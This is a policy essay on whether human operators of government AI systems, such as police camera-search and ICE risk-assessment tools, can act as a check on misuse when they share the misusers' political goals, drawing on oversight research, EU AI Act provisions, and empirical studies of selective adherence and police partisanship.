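# Human operators as a safeguard against AI misuse when the operators share the misusers' goals

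## Why a human operator is expected to stop misuse

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and can step in when something goes wrong. Governments and companies rely on it in policing, welfare, lending, medicine and war. They expect the person to catch the system's mistakes and, often, to stop anyone from using it for unauthorised purposes. Researchers have studied how people catch mistakes for decades, but they have written much less about whether the person would want to stop misuse.

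Suppose a police analyst can search a city's several thousand networked cameras for anyone. The analyst uploads a photograph, and the software lists every place where a camera recorded that face in the past month. Department policy allows such a search only for an open criminal investigation, but the software cannot check whether one exists. The analyst just ticks a box marked "authorised purpose". No supervisor has to approve the search, and no outsider reviews it afterwards. If a colleague wants to track an ex-wife, or a mayor wants to know who has been meeting a rival, the search will go ahead unless the analyst refuses to run it.

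The operator is the person who runs an AI system or acts on its output, such as the analyst here, a caseworker or a soldier. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, or can override, what it proposes. Misuse is deliberate use of a system outside the law or its authorised purpose. Sending a patrol car to the wrong door because the software confused two faces is an error, not misuse.

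Operators in public agencies usually have discretion to choose whether, when and against whom to act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the usual reason for this discretion, which is that courts, police departments and welfare offices face cases the rules didn't foresee, and people expect officials to respond to their circumstances. Discretion also makes selective enforcement possible, which is applying a rule to some people and not to others who did the same thing. One analyst might look up every climate protester who blocked a road but none of the farmers who blocked it with tractors a week later, while an analyst in the next county might do the reverse. Either analyst could defend each search individually.

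To work as a check, the analyst must see that a search is improper, have the power to stop it, and want to stop it. These three conditions, called knowledge, power and motive here, condense a longer list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has "causal power", "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), "self-control" and "fitting intentions". Power here includes self-control, the ability to settle on an action and carry it through.

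Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A corrupt analyst who knows what a search is for, and could refuse it, is fully responsible for it but useless as a safeguard. Their own example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and uses an override meant to protect applicants to change the output wherever it ranks people of colour highly.

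Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that most people who ask for a human in the loop have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report an apparent American missile launch on an early warning system. He strongly suspected, correctly, that the alarm was false, and he could decide whether to report it. He also presumably didn't want a nuclear war. Hardly anyone does, but plenty of people would like to know whom a political opponent has been meeting, so Petrov is a poor guide to how surveillance camera operators would behave.

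### What the research on oversight covers

Most of the research concerns knowledge and power. Its best-known finding is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with systems that usually work well, since a sensible person then turns to other tasks, and that a long run without trouble can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". According to the studies that Green reviews, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

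Keating recounts a September 2026 CNN report that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear components. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. Automation bias is the likely explanation, but this isn't established because the report left unclear how the analyst had used the AI.

An operator may lack the power to stop misuse for mundane reasons, such as having only two seconds to react, too many cases to read, or a stop button that does nothing. Sterz and colleagues call an option like that button a "pseudo-option", and they also apply the term to workplaces that ignore the operator's objections by default.

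In all these failures, the operator would have stepped in if they had had a clearer screen, more time or firmer backing. The same improvements also help an operator who wants the improper search to go ahead, because a clearer screen, for example, makes the target easier to find.

This literature treats operators' motives mostly as a matter of morale. Sterz and colleagues say that conscientiousness, training and good job design foster fitting intentions, while exhaustion and conflicting roles erode them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly, but expresses the hope that satisfying work will make good intentions more likely. Satisfying work may well help with a bored operator, but it is hard to see how it would stop one who is committed to the misuser's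 goals.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count motivation among the human factors, but they say the capacity to intervene depends on understanding and control. Their framework can still account for the problem, because it separates a "task layer", which contains the AI system, its users and their intentions, from an "oversight layer", whose staff monitor the task and intervene in it. The camera analyst is in both layers, so no one else monitors how the analyst uses the system.

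### Where rules rely on the operator

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The model for these is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision wherever a federal system is likely to have a high impact. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, as a Washington State law does for government decisions based on facial recognition. Companies write similar rules. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, told agencies to encourage staff to override the tool's scores where their professional judgement differed.

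Those rules mainly address errors, bias and rigid decisions, but others cover misuse directly. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes wording familiar from the OECD's AI principles, under which oversight should address "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse".

The EU's AI Act comes close to expecting human operators to stop misuse. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, human oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. This includes innocent mishandling and also foreseeable abuse,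 such as a police officer looking up an ex-wife.

Article 14 then sets out what the provider must enable the overseers to do. They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

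Every item is a form of knowledge or power. Article 26 requires the organisation that deploys the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but it also sets no requirement about motive or conflicting interests. However, the Act does not rely on the operator alone. Police who run targeted face searches on recorded footage will need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions, and must document each use. For some biometric systems, a second person must confirm a match.

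None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted one finished standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development. Systems already in service before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installs a camera search today could therefore run it unaltered for more than three years before Article 14 applied to it.

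### The assumptions the European Data Protection Supervisor listed

*TechDispatch #2/2025* lists twelve mistaken beliefs about oversight, in three groups. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published it in September 2025.

- About the technology: that systems will operate only in the conditions their makers planned for, and that they will hand control to a person when a case is unusual.
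- About people and machines together: that automation does not influence human judgement; that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; that operators have the authority to decide; that human and machine combined do better; that operators have a working means of override; that explanations and transparency improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
- About people: that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they will have "fitting intentions".

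Eleven of these can mislead an organisation even when its operators mean well. For example, Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change a category, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

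Only the entry on intentions bears on misuse. In it, the EDPS warns that operators with ill intentions can make risks worse, and that system and reviewer may "converge in producing unfair outcomes", for instance by overcharging consumers for loans. The example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against welfare claimants' reported income. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets.

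Robodebt's staff wanted to meet their targets, and nothing in the EDPS account suggests that they wanted claimants to receive false debts. That makes it a milder case of shared goals than it may look, since many of them would presumably have checked the notices if their targets had been different. Operators share the misusers' goal in a stricter sense when they want the outcome of the misuse itself, and changing their targets would not change that. The EDPS recommends clear roles, ethical training, an accountable workplace culture and a say for the people affected. Management supplies the first three, so they offer little protection where management is asking for the misuse.

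### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green draws a harsher conclusion from similar evidence, arguing that oversight policies make flawed systems look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits. In Green's account, people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often add their own biases.

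Oversight policies also shift blame onto human operators. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system faulted the officers who had used it. The police chief called the investigative work "sloppy", even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to install the system were mainly responsible.

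Green's proposed remedy is institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why a decision should involve an algorithm at all, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has something like the second stage, a 2018 ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

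The evidence on whether people catch automated errors is mixed, which gives some support for keeping a person in the decision. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did so, and Green acknowledges an evaluation in which staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Gaube and colleagues treat the operator as one layer of oversight among several. Developers look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers enforce the rules, but the operator can stop a single output before it does harm.

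Where misuse is the worry, the better reply is that spotting it takes a different skill from spotting a bad prediction. An operator who has no idea whether a risk score of seven should have been a five may still tell at once that the chief's ex-wife is not a suspect. If an operator has to approve the search, the chief also needs at least one accomplice, who might refuse, stall, or tell a reporter. Green explicitly does not propose removing people from decisions.

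This reply holds only as far as the operator's wishes differ from the chief's. Where they coincide, the complaint about false security applies fully, because the department can point to a human in the loop who was never going to object. Institutional oversight does not entirely close the gap, because it mainly reviews systems before adoption. Misuse usually comes later, when a properly approved system correctly finds the person its operator is looking for. Green does want agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a tool, including whether overrides differ by race, but the value of that monitoring depends a good deal on who reads the results.

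### Whose law defines misuse

Misuse is better defined by law and authorised purpose than by whether the ends are bad, because people disagree about ends along political lines. An operator who shares the goal of a search will sincerely regard it as a good use, while a reviewer from the other party will see abuse in the same log entry. Both can check the search against law and authorised purpose, whoever is in office. The drawback is that a cruel use the law permits does not count as misuse, however strong the objections to it.

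The definition is hard to apply when two governments' laws conflict. In late August 2026 New York began to enforce a ban on 287(g) agreements, under which the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) deputises local police for some of its work. Fifteen sheriffs sued, according to *As Democratic-led states block ICE cooperation deals, local sheriffs push back* (Diaz, 2026). One of them, Robert Milby of Wayne County, said, "I answer to the voters. I don't answer to the governor." Seventeen sheriffs have sued Maryland over a similar ban, and the Justice Department has sued New York and Virginia. Texas took the opposite position in 2017, when it outlawed "sanctuary" policies and sued Travis County for failing to help federal immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court upheld most of the Texas law.

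If a state forbids local officers to run camera searches for immigration agents, and an agent asks the analyst for one, the search would serve a federal purpose but break the state's rule. Roderick Hills Jr., a law professor at New York University whom Diaz interviewed, says that in earlier disputes judges backed the state over its own municipalities, because a city "has no right against the state that created it". On that view, the search is misuse as long as the state's ban stands, because the analyst's authority over the cameras comes from the state. In a state with a law like Texas's, the same search could be proper, and refusing to run it could break the law.

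A court may strike down one of the bans, and the same conduct would then be judged differently. For now, an analyst can cite federal law if they want to help the agent, or state law if they want to refuse. An agency can limit this discretion by writing down, before any request arrives, which rule governs its system and which purposes it has authorised.

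## List the points at which the operator decides

Rules on human oversight tend to focus on the moment when a person approves or overrides what the system proposes, but operators make many other decisions. The camera analyst chooses a photograph before the software proposes anything, and later chooses what to tell the supervisor. To judge whether its analysts would act as a check on misuse, a police department first needs a list of every point at which an analyst who favours certain people or a certain outcome could steer the result.

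### Why frontline staff have so much room

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. These workers have more cases than time, and their goals are often vague or in conflict, so they ration their attention and develop their own routines. Lipsky argued that these routines and choices together are the policy the public gets, even if the legislature wrote something different.

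Most of the workers Lipsky describes are coping with pressure, and few are pursuing a cause. But an officer who can skip a case because the shift is ending can also skip it because the suspect is an ally, and both decisions look the same to a supervisor.

Often the supervisor sees nothing. *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, a 1960 article by the Yale law professor Joseph Goldstein, explains why. An arrest produces paperwork and involves a prosecutor and perhaps a judge, but a decision not to arrest usually leaves no record, so nobody reviews it. Goldstein's examples included police who let informants off drug offences in return for information, and police who dropped assault cases when the victim would not sign a complaint. The lack of records also makes selective enforcement hard to measure.

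Computers have since moved some of this discretion from caseworkers to designers, lawyers and IT staff, who have a great deal to decide when they turn a statute into software. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials once judged each case themselves. Later they worked through it on a screen that limited their options, and eventually software handled nearly every case alone, leaving hardly any caseworker with anything to decide. When a camera photographs a speeding car, for example, the system finds the owner from the number plate and posts a fine.

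With a camera search tool, people make decisions at two points. Somebody the analyst may never have met picks the settings, and the analyst then picks the target.

### A camera search from start to finish

Suppose the police department adds a risk score to its camera search. Whenever the software recognises a person, it estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely that person is to commit a violent offence. It uses arrest records, known associates and anything analysts have entered before, and it raises an alert at 60 or above. The table follows one search through the department. The people an analyst might favour or dislike are the climate protesters and farmers who each blocked a road.

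| Decision | What a partial person could do | What record it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to search | Look up the organisers of one blockade and ignore the other | An entry for each person searched, nothing for the rest |
| What to enter | Describe the same conduct as "suspected violence" for one group and "traffic obstruction" for the other, or upload a blurred photograph of a friend | The entry as typed |
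| Which alerts to follow | Send patrols to one group's alerts first | A dispatch record |
| Which alerts to drop | Close an ally's alert as a poor match, or let it expire | One click, or nothing |
| When to override | Raise a low score, or lower a high one, on the strength of "local knowledge" | The new score, perhaps with a reason |
| What to report upward | Tell the supervisor about one group's offences only | The report, without what it leaves out |
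| Where to set the threshold, and what counts towards the score | Give heavy weight to an offence typical of one group (a manager or vendor usually decides this) | A settings file that few outsiders ever see |

Requiring a person to approve each result covers only a small part of this table. The EU's AI Act will require a second person to confirm the match in some biometric systems, which is sensible protection against mistaken identity. But if the first analyst searches only for climate protesters, the second will correctly confirm each match and never learn that nobody searched for the farmers.

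For the last row, suppose the score adds 20 points for an earlier arrest at a demonstration and nothing for an earlier fine for blocking a road with a vehicle. A protester with such an arrest and a farmer with such a fine each have 45 points from everything else. The protester's total of 65 sets off an alert, while the farmer's 45 does not. Even an analyst who treats every alert fairly will then investigate only the protester. If the manager swaps the two weights, the result reverses. Whoever sets the weights therefore belongs on the list, even if that person has never run a search.

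To make this list, a reviewer does better to follow some real cases through the department, including some that led to no result, than to rely on written procedures, because much of what Lipsky described consists of habits that nobody wrote down. At each step, the reviewer asks who could have acted differently, what would have happened if that person had done nothing, and who would have noticed.

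### How people use a machine's advice

The rows on alerts and overrides matter only if operators choose which of the machine's recommendations to follow. If automation bias were strong enough, they would follow every recommendation, and their own wishes would have little effect. The alternative is selective adherence, in which operators follow advice that fits their prior views and set aside advice that does not. An operator who does this can make an even-handed tool serve one side by acting only on the advice that favors it.

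Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested both ideas in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members, a role lay volunteers do hold there, and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written assessment from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. About half, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

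In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants. For others, the teacher was named El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The percentages below are the shares of participants who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
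|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The comparisons by name cover only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

Automation bias did not appear in the experiments. Most participants overrode the score, and no experiment found them significantly more likely to follow an algorithm than a consultant. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials could become more deferential as they get used to systems that perform well, and AI systems have improved enormously since 2021.

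The second experiment did show selective adherence, since participants were more willing to act on a bad score when it belonged to El Amrani. The evidence is fairly thin. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 two-sided), although the researchers had registered their prediction in advance. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share willing to act on it rose from 6.2% for a Dutch name to 12.9% for El Amrani, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. The sample was too small to establish whether the two groups really differed. But people in surveys like to appear fair, so this kind of experiment probably understates discrimination.

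Civil servants showed the reverse pattern and were less likely to dismiss El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier. The tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its criteria, to flag applications for childcare benefit as high-risk, and staff checked the flagged applications by hand. The authority singled out tens of thousands of families, often because of their ethnic background. It wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The system had a human in the loop, but the staff who checked the flags had the same bias as the people who had chosen the criteria.

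A third of the civil servants in the experiment named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. They may have become more alert to discrimination, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe. They may also have wanted to look good to a survey panel with links to the government, which the researchers concede is plausible. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Police officers also seem to prefer advice that agrees with them. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed 124 Dutch street officers a realistic mock-up of a system that helps police close off the area around a crime. The officers worked through three similar scenarios, which gave 294 usable observations. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others did not, and only some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice that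 matched their intuition, and adding an explanation made no difference.

Selten and colleagues observe that this finding is partly reassuring, because officers who don't trust a machine blindly can correct its mistakes. An experienced officer who rejects odd advice about where to put a cordon may well be right. But if officers set aside advice that contradicts them, a department cannot count on a fair system to correct an unfair officer.

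The European Commission ran an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), reports that participants were just as likely to follow a system that ignored fairness as one programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of participants' own prejudices. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

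This seems to conflict with the Dutch police study, because the professionals did not separate good advice from bad. Perhaps they could not tell the two apart, whereas the police officers knew at once when a recommendation contradicted them. Like the officers, a camera analyst will usually be able to tell, because it takes no expertise to see that an alert concerns a political ally.

None of these experiments measured whether participants wanted a political outcome, which is different from holding a stereotype or having a hunch. Someone who wrongly believes that Moroccan-Dutch teachers are worse may still want to keep the best teachers, so better information or a public scandal could change their decisions. But an analyst who wants to damage a political movement may already have an accurate picture of its members. The gap of about four percentage points in the second Dutch experiment is therefore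 weak evidence of how far such an analyst would go. The participants also had no boss, no colleagues and nothing at stake.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

A US immigration tool provides evidence from real decisions by officers whose union had taken a political side. In 2012 ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, began using software called the Risk Classification Assessment on the migrants it arrested. The software scored each person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, then recommended release, release on bond, detention, or a decision by a supervisor. Supervisors could override any recommendation. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), the government intended the tool to curb detention.

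Many officers disliked it. A lawsuit on behalf of ICE agents had challenged the Obama administration's immigration policy in 2012, and the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump in 2016. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million of the tool's assessments from those years and the objections that officers and supervisors recorded. Officers objected more often when the tool rated someone low-risk than when it rated them high-risk. As the 2016 election approached, their objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, even though the algorithm had not changed.

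The timing suggests that politics affected how officers used the tool, and Koulish and Calvo also found a shift in the days after the union's endorsement. The evidence is still indirect, because they inferred the officers' preferences from the lawsuit, the endorsement and the pattern of objections. They found that caseloads affected the objections too.

The administration responded to the resistance by repeatedly rewriting the tool, which went through 19 versions by the end of 2016. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the scoring rules and traced the changes. ICE altered the points for certain offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that people the tool had once rated a low danger were now rated moderate. It also narrowed the categories for which the tool would recommend release or bond, and left more cases to supervisors. The aim was to reduce overrides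 by making the tool agree with supervisors more often. The tool's settings thus came to reflect some of the frontline officers' preferences, under a president whose policies the officers' representatives opposed.

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed this in a statement quoted in the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The department said the change aligned the tool with an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than 90% of cases.

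Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions just before and just after the change, assuming that little else would have shifted overnight. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers accepted recommendations to detain at almost the same rate as before, although the tool now made far more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing option from that of other changes made to the scoring at the same time.

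Before the change, officers rejected the tool's advice to release someone well over half the time but almost never rejected its advice to detain. By contrast, in one set of results that Hausman cites, judges in criminal bail cases overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. The ICE pattern looks like selective adherence, but it may also reflect the officers' position, since they answer to supervisors and judges do not. An officer who expects a release to be reversed, or expects trouble if it goes wrong, has reason to detain regardless of politics.

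Whether any of this was misuse depends on the law. Detainees in New York sued in 2020, alleging that ICE's field office there had stopped considering release at all. The government did not dispute that officers had to assess each person individually, and it insisted that they were doing so. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) sets out the office's own figures, which Hausman had analysed for the detainees' lawyers:

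| New York field office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Rated low-risk: released or bond set | 47% | about 4% |

ICE replied that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. Judge Hellerstein noted that ICE had not claimed any sudden rise in the number of such people around 2017, and wrote that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". His ruling was preliminary and concerned the office's practice. He found that the detainees would probably be able to prove a no-release policy, but did not decide whether a tool that cannot recommend release is itself unlawful. On that finding, the blanket detention in New York was probably misuse in the sense used here, while the change to the software may have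 been a lawful, though badly disclosed, change of policy.

The software is unlikely to explain everything that happened in New York. Releases halved nationally but fell much further there, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the New York baseline reaches back to 2013, when release was more common. Local supervisors also had discretion. Under the training materials that Evans and Koulish obtained, they were to override the tool wherever it conflicted with local policy on detention and bond, so an unwritten office custom could take precedence over the national settings.

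Hellerstein ordered the office to return to its practice from before June 2017. That December, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which represented the detainees, told the court that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool and that ICE's witness could not identify any substantive policy change. The parties settled in 2022. In August 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE had broken the settlement too. Newsday reported that the office had released 0.8% of the people covered between March 2022 and February 2025, and had set bond for 0.4%. Joe Biden was president for nearly all of that time, so a change of party in the White House had not restored the old practice either.

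An outsider would have had trouble listing all of ICE's decision points. Evans and Koulish needed more than six years of information requests, appeals and litigation to get the scoring rules, and they never received any evidence on which the agency had based the weights. The immigration judges who reviewed detention decisions did not see the tool's recommendations.

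## Find out whether operators act on the side they have taken

The researchers who studied ICE's risk tool could only infer what its officers wanted, and an assessor elsewhere usually has even less evidence. A police chief may know that most of the department's camera analysts vote the same way and that several complain about climate protesters. Those analysts may still follow the rules on every search, because they take pride in the job, fear dismissal, or have never thought of using the cameras for politics. Operators who hold such views fail as a check only if they act on them or let a colleague do so.

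Officials sometimes act on the side they have taken, and on a large scale. Emil Gumbel, a German statistician and pacifist, counted the political murders of the early Weimar Republic in *Vier Jahre politischer Mord* ("Four Years of Political Murder", 1922). He attributed about 350 to the right and about 20 to the left. More than 300 of the right-wing killings went entirely unpunished, while most of the left-wing ones led to heavy sentences. Many of the judges had served under the Kaiser and had little sympathy for the republic. Gumbel was a campaigner, and the killings differed in kind, since troops committed many of the right-wing ones while putting down uprisings. But such differences are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

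The evidence on American police, sheriffs and election officials is much more mixed. Some of the largest studies find almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans, while others find a clear one. This research mostly concerns lawful discretion, such as which driver to stop, and it uses party as a stand-in for what officials want.

### Officers doing the same work

American police officers are more Republican than the people they police. *Political diversity in U.S. police agencies* (Ba, Ge and colleagues, 2025) matched the staff lists of 99 of the country's 100 largest local forces to voter files, and estimated that 32% of the officers were Republicans, compared with 14% of adults in the places they served. In Rochester, New York, at least 55% of officers and 10% of residents were Republicans, while in Birmingham, Alabama, the shares were 32% and 27%.

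Arrest totals alone cannot show whether these officers act on their party's views, because an officer with many arrests may just work nights in a violent district. A fair comparison needs all the cases in which an officer could have acted, including those in which the officer did nothing. Since decisions not to act rarely leave a record, Ba and colleagues used duty rosters from Chicago and Houston instead. They compared Democratic and Republican officers who worked the same beat and the same eight-hour shift, on the same day of the week in the same month, assuming that these officers encountered much the same people. The Chicago data cover 6.7 million shifts by almost 12,000 officers from 2012 to 2019, and the Houston data cover 1.2 million shifts by about 2,400 officers from 2017 to 2020.

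After correcting for their many comparisons, Ba and colleagues found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican officers in stops, arrests or uses of force in either city. When they compared officers of the same race, the one difference they found was that White Democrats in Chicago made slightly more arrests for violent crime than White Republicans, by 0.04 per 100 shifts.

The Chicago finding is fairly strong, because the same method detected other differences between officers. Black officers there made 8.9 fewer stops per 100 shifts than White officers in the same circumstances, or 28% fewer. A party difference close to that size would almost certainly have shown up.

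The evidence from Houston is less convincing. Republican officers used force against Black civilians 0.3 more times per 100 shifts than Democratic officers did, in a department that averaged about 3.5 uses of force per 100 shifts against people of all races. This gap would matter if it were real, but with so many comparisons it could easily be chance. The records were also poor, because someone had apparently deleted every 8 from the dates and times in the use-of-force data, and the researchers had to guess the missing digits.

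Goncalves and Tuttle (2024) reached a different result for Dallas in a draft paper, *Police Work and Political Identity*. They followed the city's police officers month by month from 2015 to 2019 and counted an officer as Republican if the officer had ever voted in a Republican primary. They compared officers who worked in the same patrol division in the same month, had answered similar numbers of calls and had similar experience.

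| Per officer per month | Average, all officers | Republicans compared with others | The same comparison, White officers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 2.51 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| Arrests for misdemeanours | 1.98 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Uses of force | 0.094 | +0.028 | +0.026 |
| Share of arrests that led to a conviction | 33.8% | +1.5 points | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Complaints upheld | 0.007 | −0.002 | −0.003 |

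The Republicans' extra arrests equaled 18% of the average, and their extra uses of force about 30%. Hispanic officers did not differ significantly by party on any of these measures, and Black Republicans made slightly fewer felony arrests than other Black officers.

The Dallas and Chicago results may disagree partly because the studies used different methods, though the cities themselves may also differ. Dallas has only seven patrol divisions, so two officers in the same division can work quite different streets and hours. If Republicans tend to take the busier shifts, they will make more arrests even if they treat each situation as a Democrat would. Goncalves and Tuttle also calculated their margins of error by division and month, whereas Ba and colleagues did so by officer. One unusually aggressive officer can contribute up to 60 monthly observations in Dallas, so the results there are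 probably less certain than they look.

Even at face value, the Dallas figures are hard to read as partisanship. Republican officers made more arrests, but courts convicted slightly more often in their cases, and the department upheld fewer complaints against them. These officers could just be policing more actively, which a chief might welcome or dislike without seeing it as an effort to help one side.

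Samuel Donahue's *The Politics of Police* (2023) comes closer to showing unequal treatment. Donahue linked more than five million Florida Highway Patrol traffic stops from 2012 to 2020 to the officers' voter registrations. According to the American Sociological Association's *White Police Membership in Republican Party Associated with Racial Bias, Study Finds* (2023), the racial gap in how often officers searched the drivers they stopped was larger among White Republicans than among White Democrats.

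Ba and colleagues object that these records include only drivers whom an officer chose to stop, so the Black and White drivers in them may not be comparable. One of Donahue's tests avoids this problem by comparing the drivers whom officers stopped before sunset with those they stopped after it, when it is harder to see who is driving. The test detected no difference between officers of different parties in how often they stopped Black drivers, but it was too weak to rule one out. Donahue also matched only 68% of the officers to a voter record.

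Donahue leaves open whether party affiliation makes officers more biased or biased officers join the party. An assessor doesn't need to know which, because party would help to predict an officer's conduct either way. The direction of causation matters more to someone who hopes to change that conduct.

### Party as a guide to what operators want

Sheriffs offer a harder test, since most run under a party label and have wide discretion. For example, they choose whether to honor a detainer, which is a request from ICE to hold an immigrant for up to 48 hours beyond the scheduled release date. Thompson (2020), in *How Partisan Is Local Law Enforcement?*, collected the results of more than 3,200 partisan sheriff elections and compared counties where a Democrat had barely won with counties where a Republican had barely won. These counties should be alike in other respects, so any difference in how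 their sheriffs treat detainers should come from the sheriff.

Estimates of how a Democratic win changed the share of detainers that ended with ICE taking custody ranged from a drop of six percentage points to a rise of one, and none was distinguishable from zero. Thompson's preferred estimate does not rule out a drop of up to about ten points. State law had a much larger effect. After California restricted compliance, the rate among its sheriffs fell by about 40 points in a single year, while the rate elsewhere barely changed.

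Thompson found it more plausible that these sheriffs already had similar views on immigration enforcement than that they put their politics aside. In 2012 surveys, Republican members of the public were nearly 50 percentage points more likely than Democrats in the same counties to want police to ask people about their immigration status. Among sheriffs the gap was under ten points, mainly because Democratic sheriffs were more conservative on the question than other Democrats. Democratic sheriffs who gave money to candidates for state or federal office still mostly gave it to their own party. Nearly all sheriffs have worked in law enforcement, which may shape their views or attract people who already think alike.

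This makes party a poor proxy for a shared goal. It also makes a finding of no party difference much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose every Democratic and Republican analyst in a camera unit would be glad to see the climate protesters' organisers followed. A comparison by party would show no difference, and nobody in the unit would refuse the search. The Chicago result suggests that Democratic and Republican officers behave alike, but it has the same limitation, because both groups could be treating everyone fairly or treating the same people badly.

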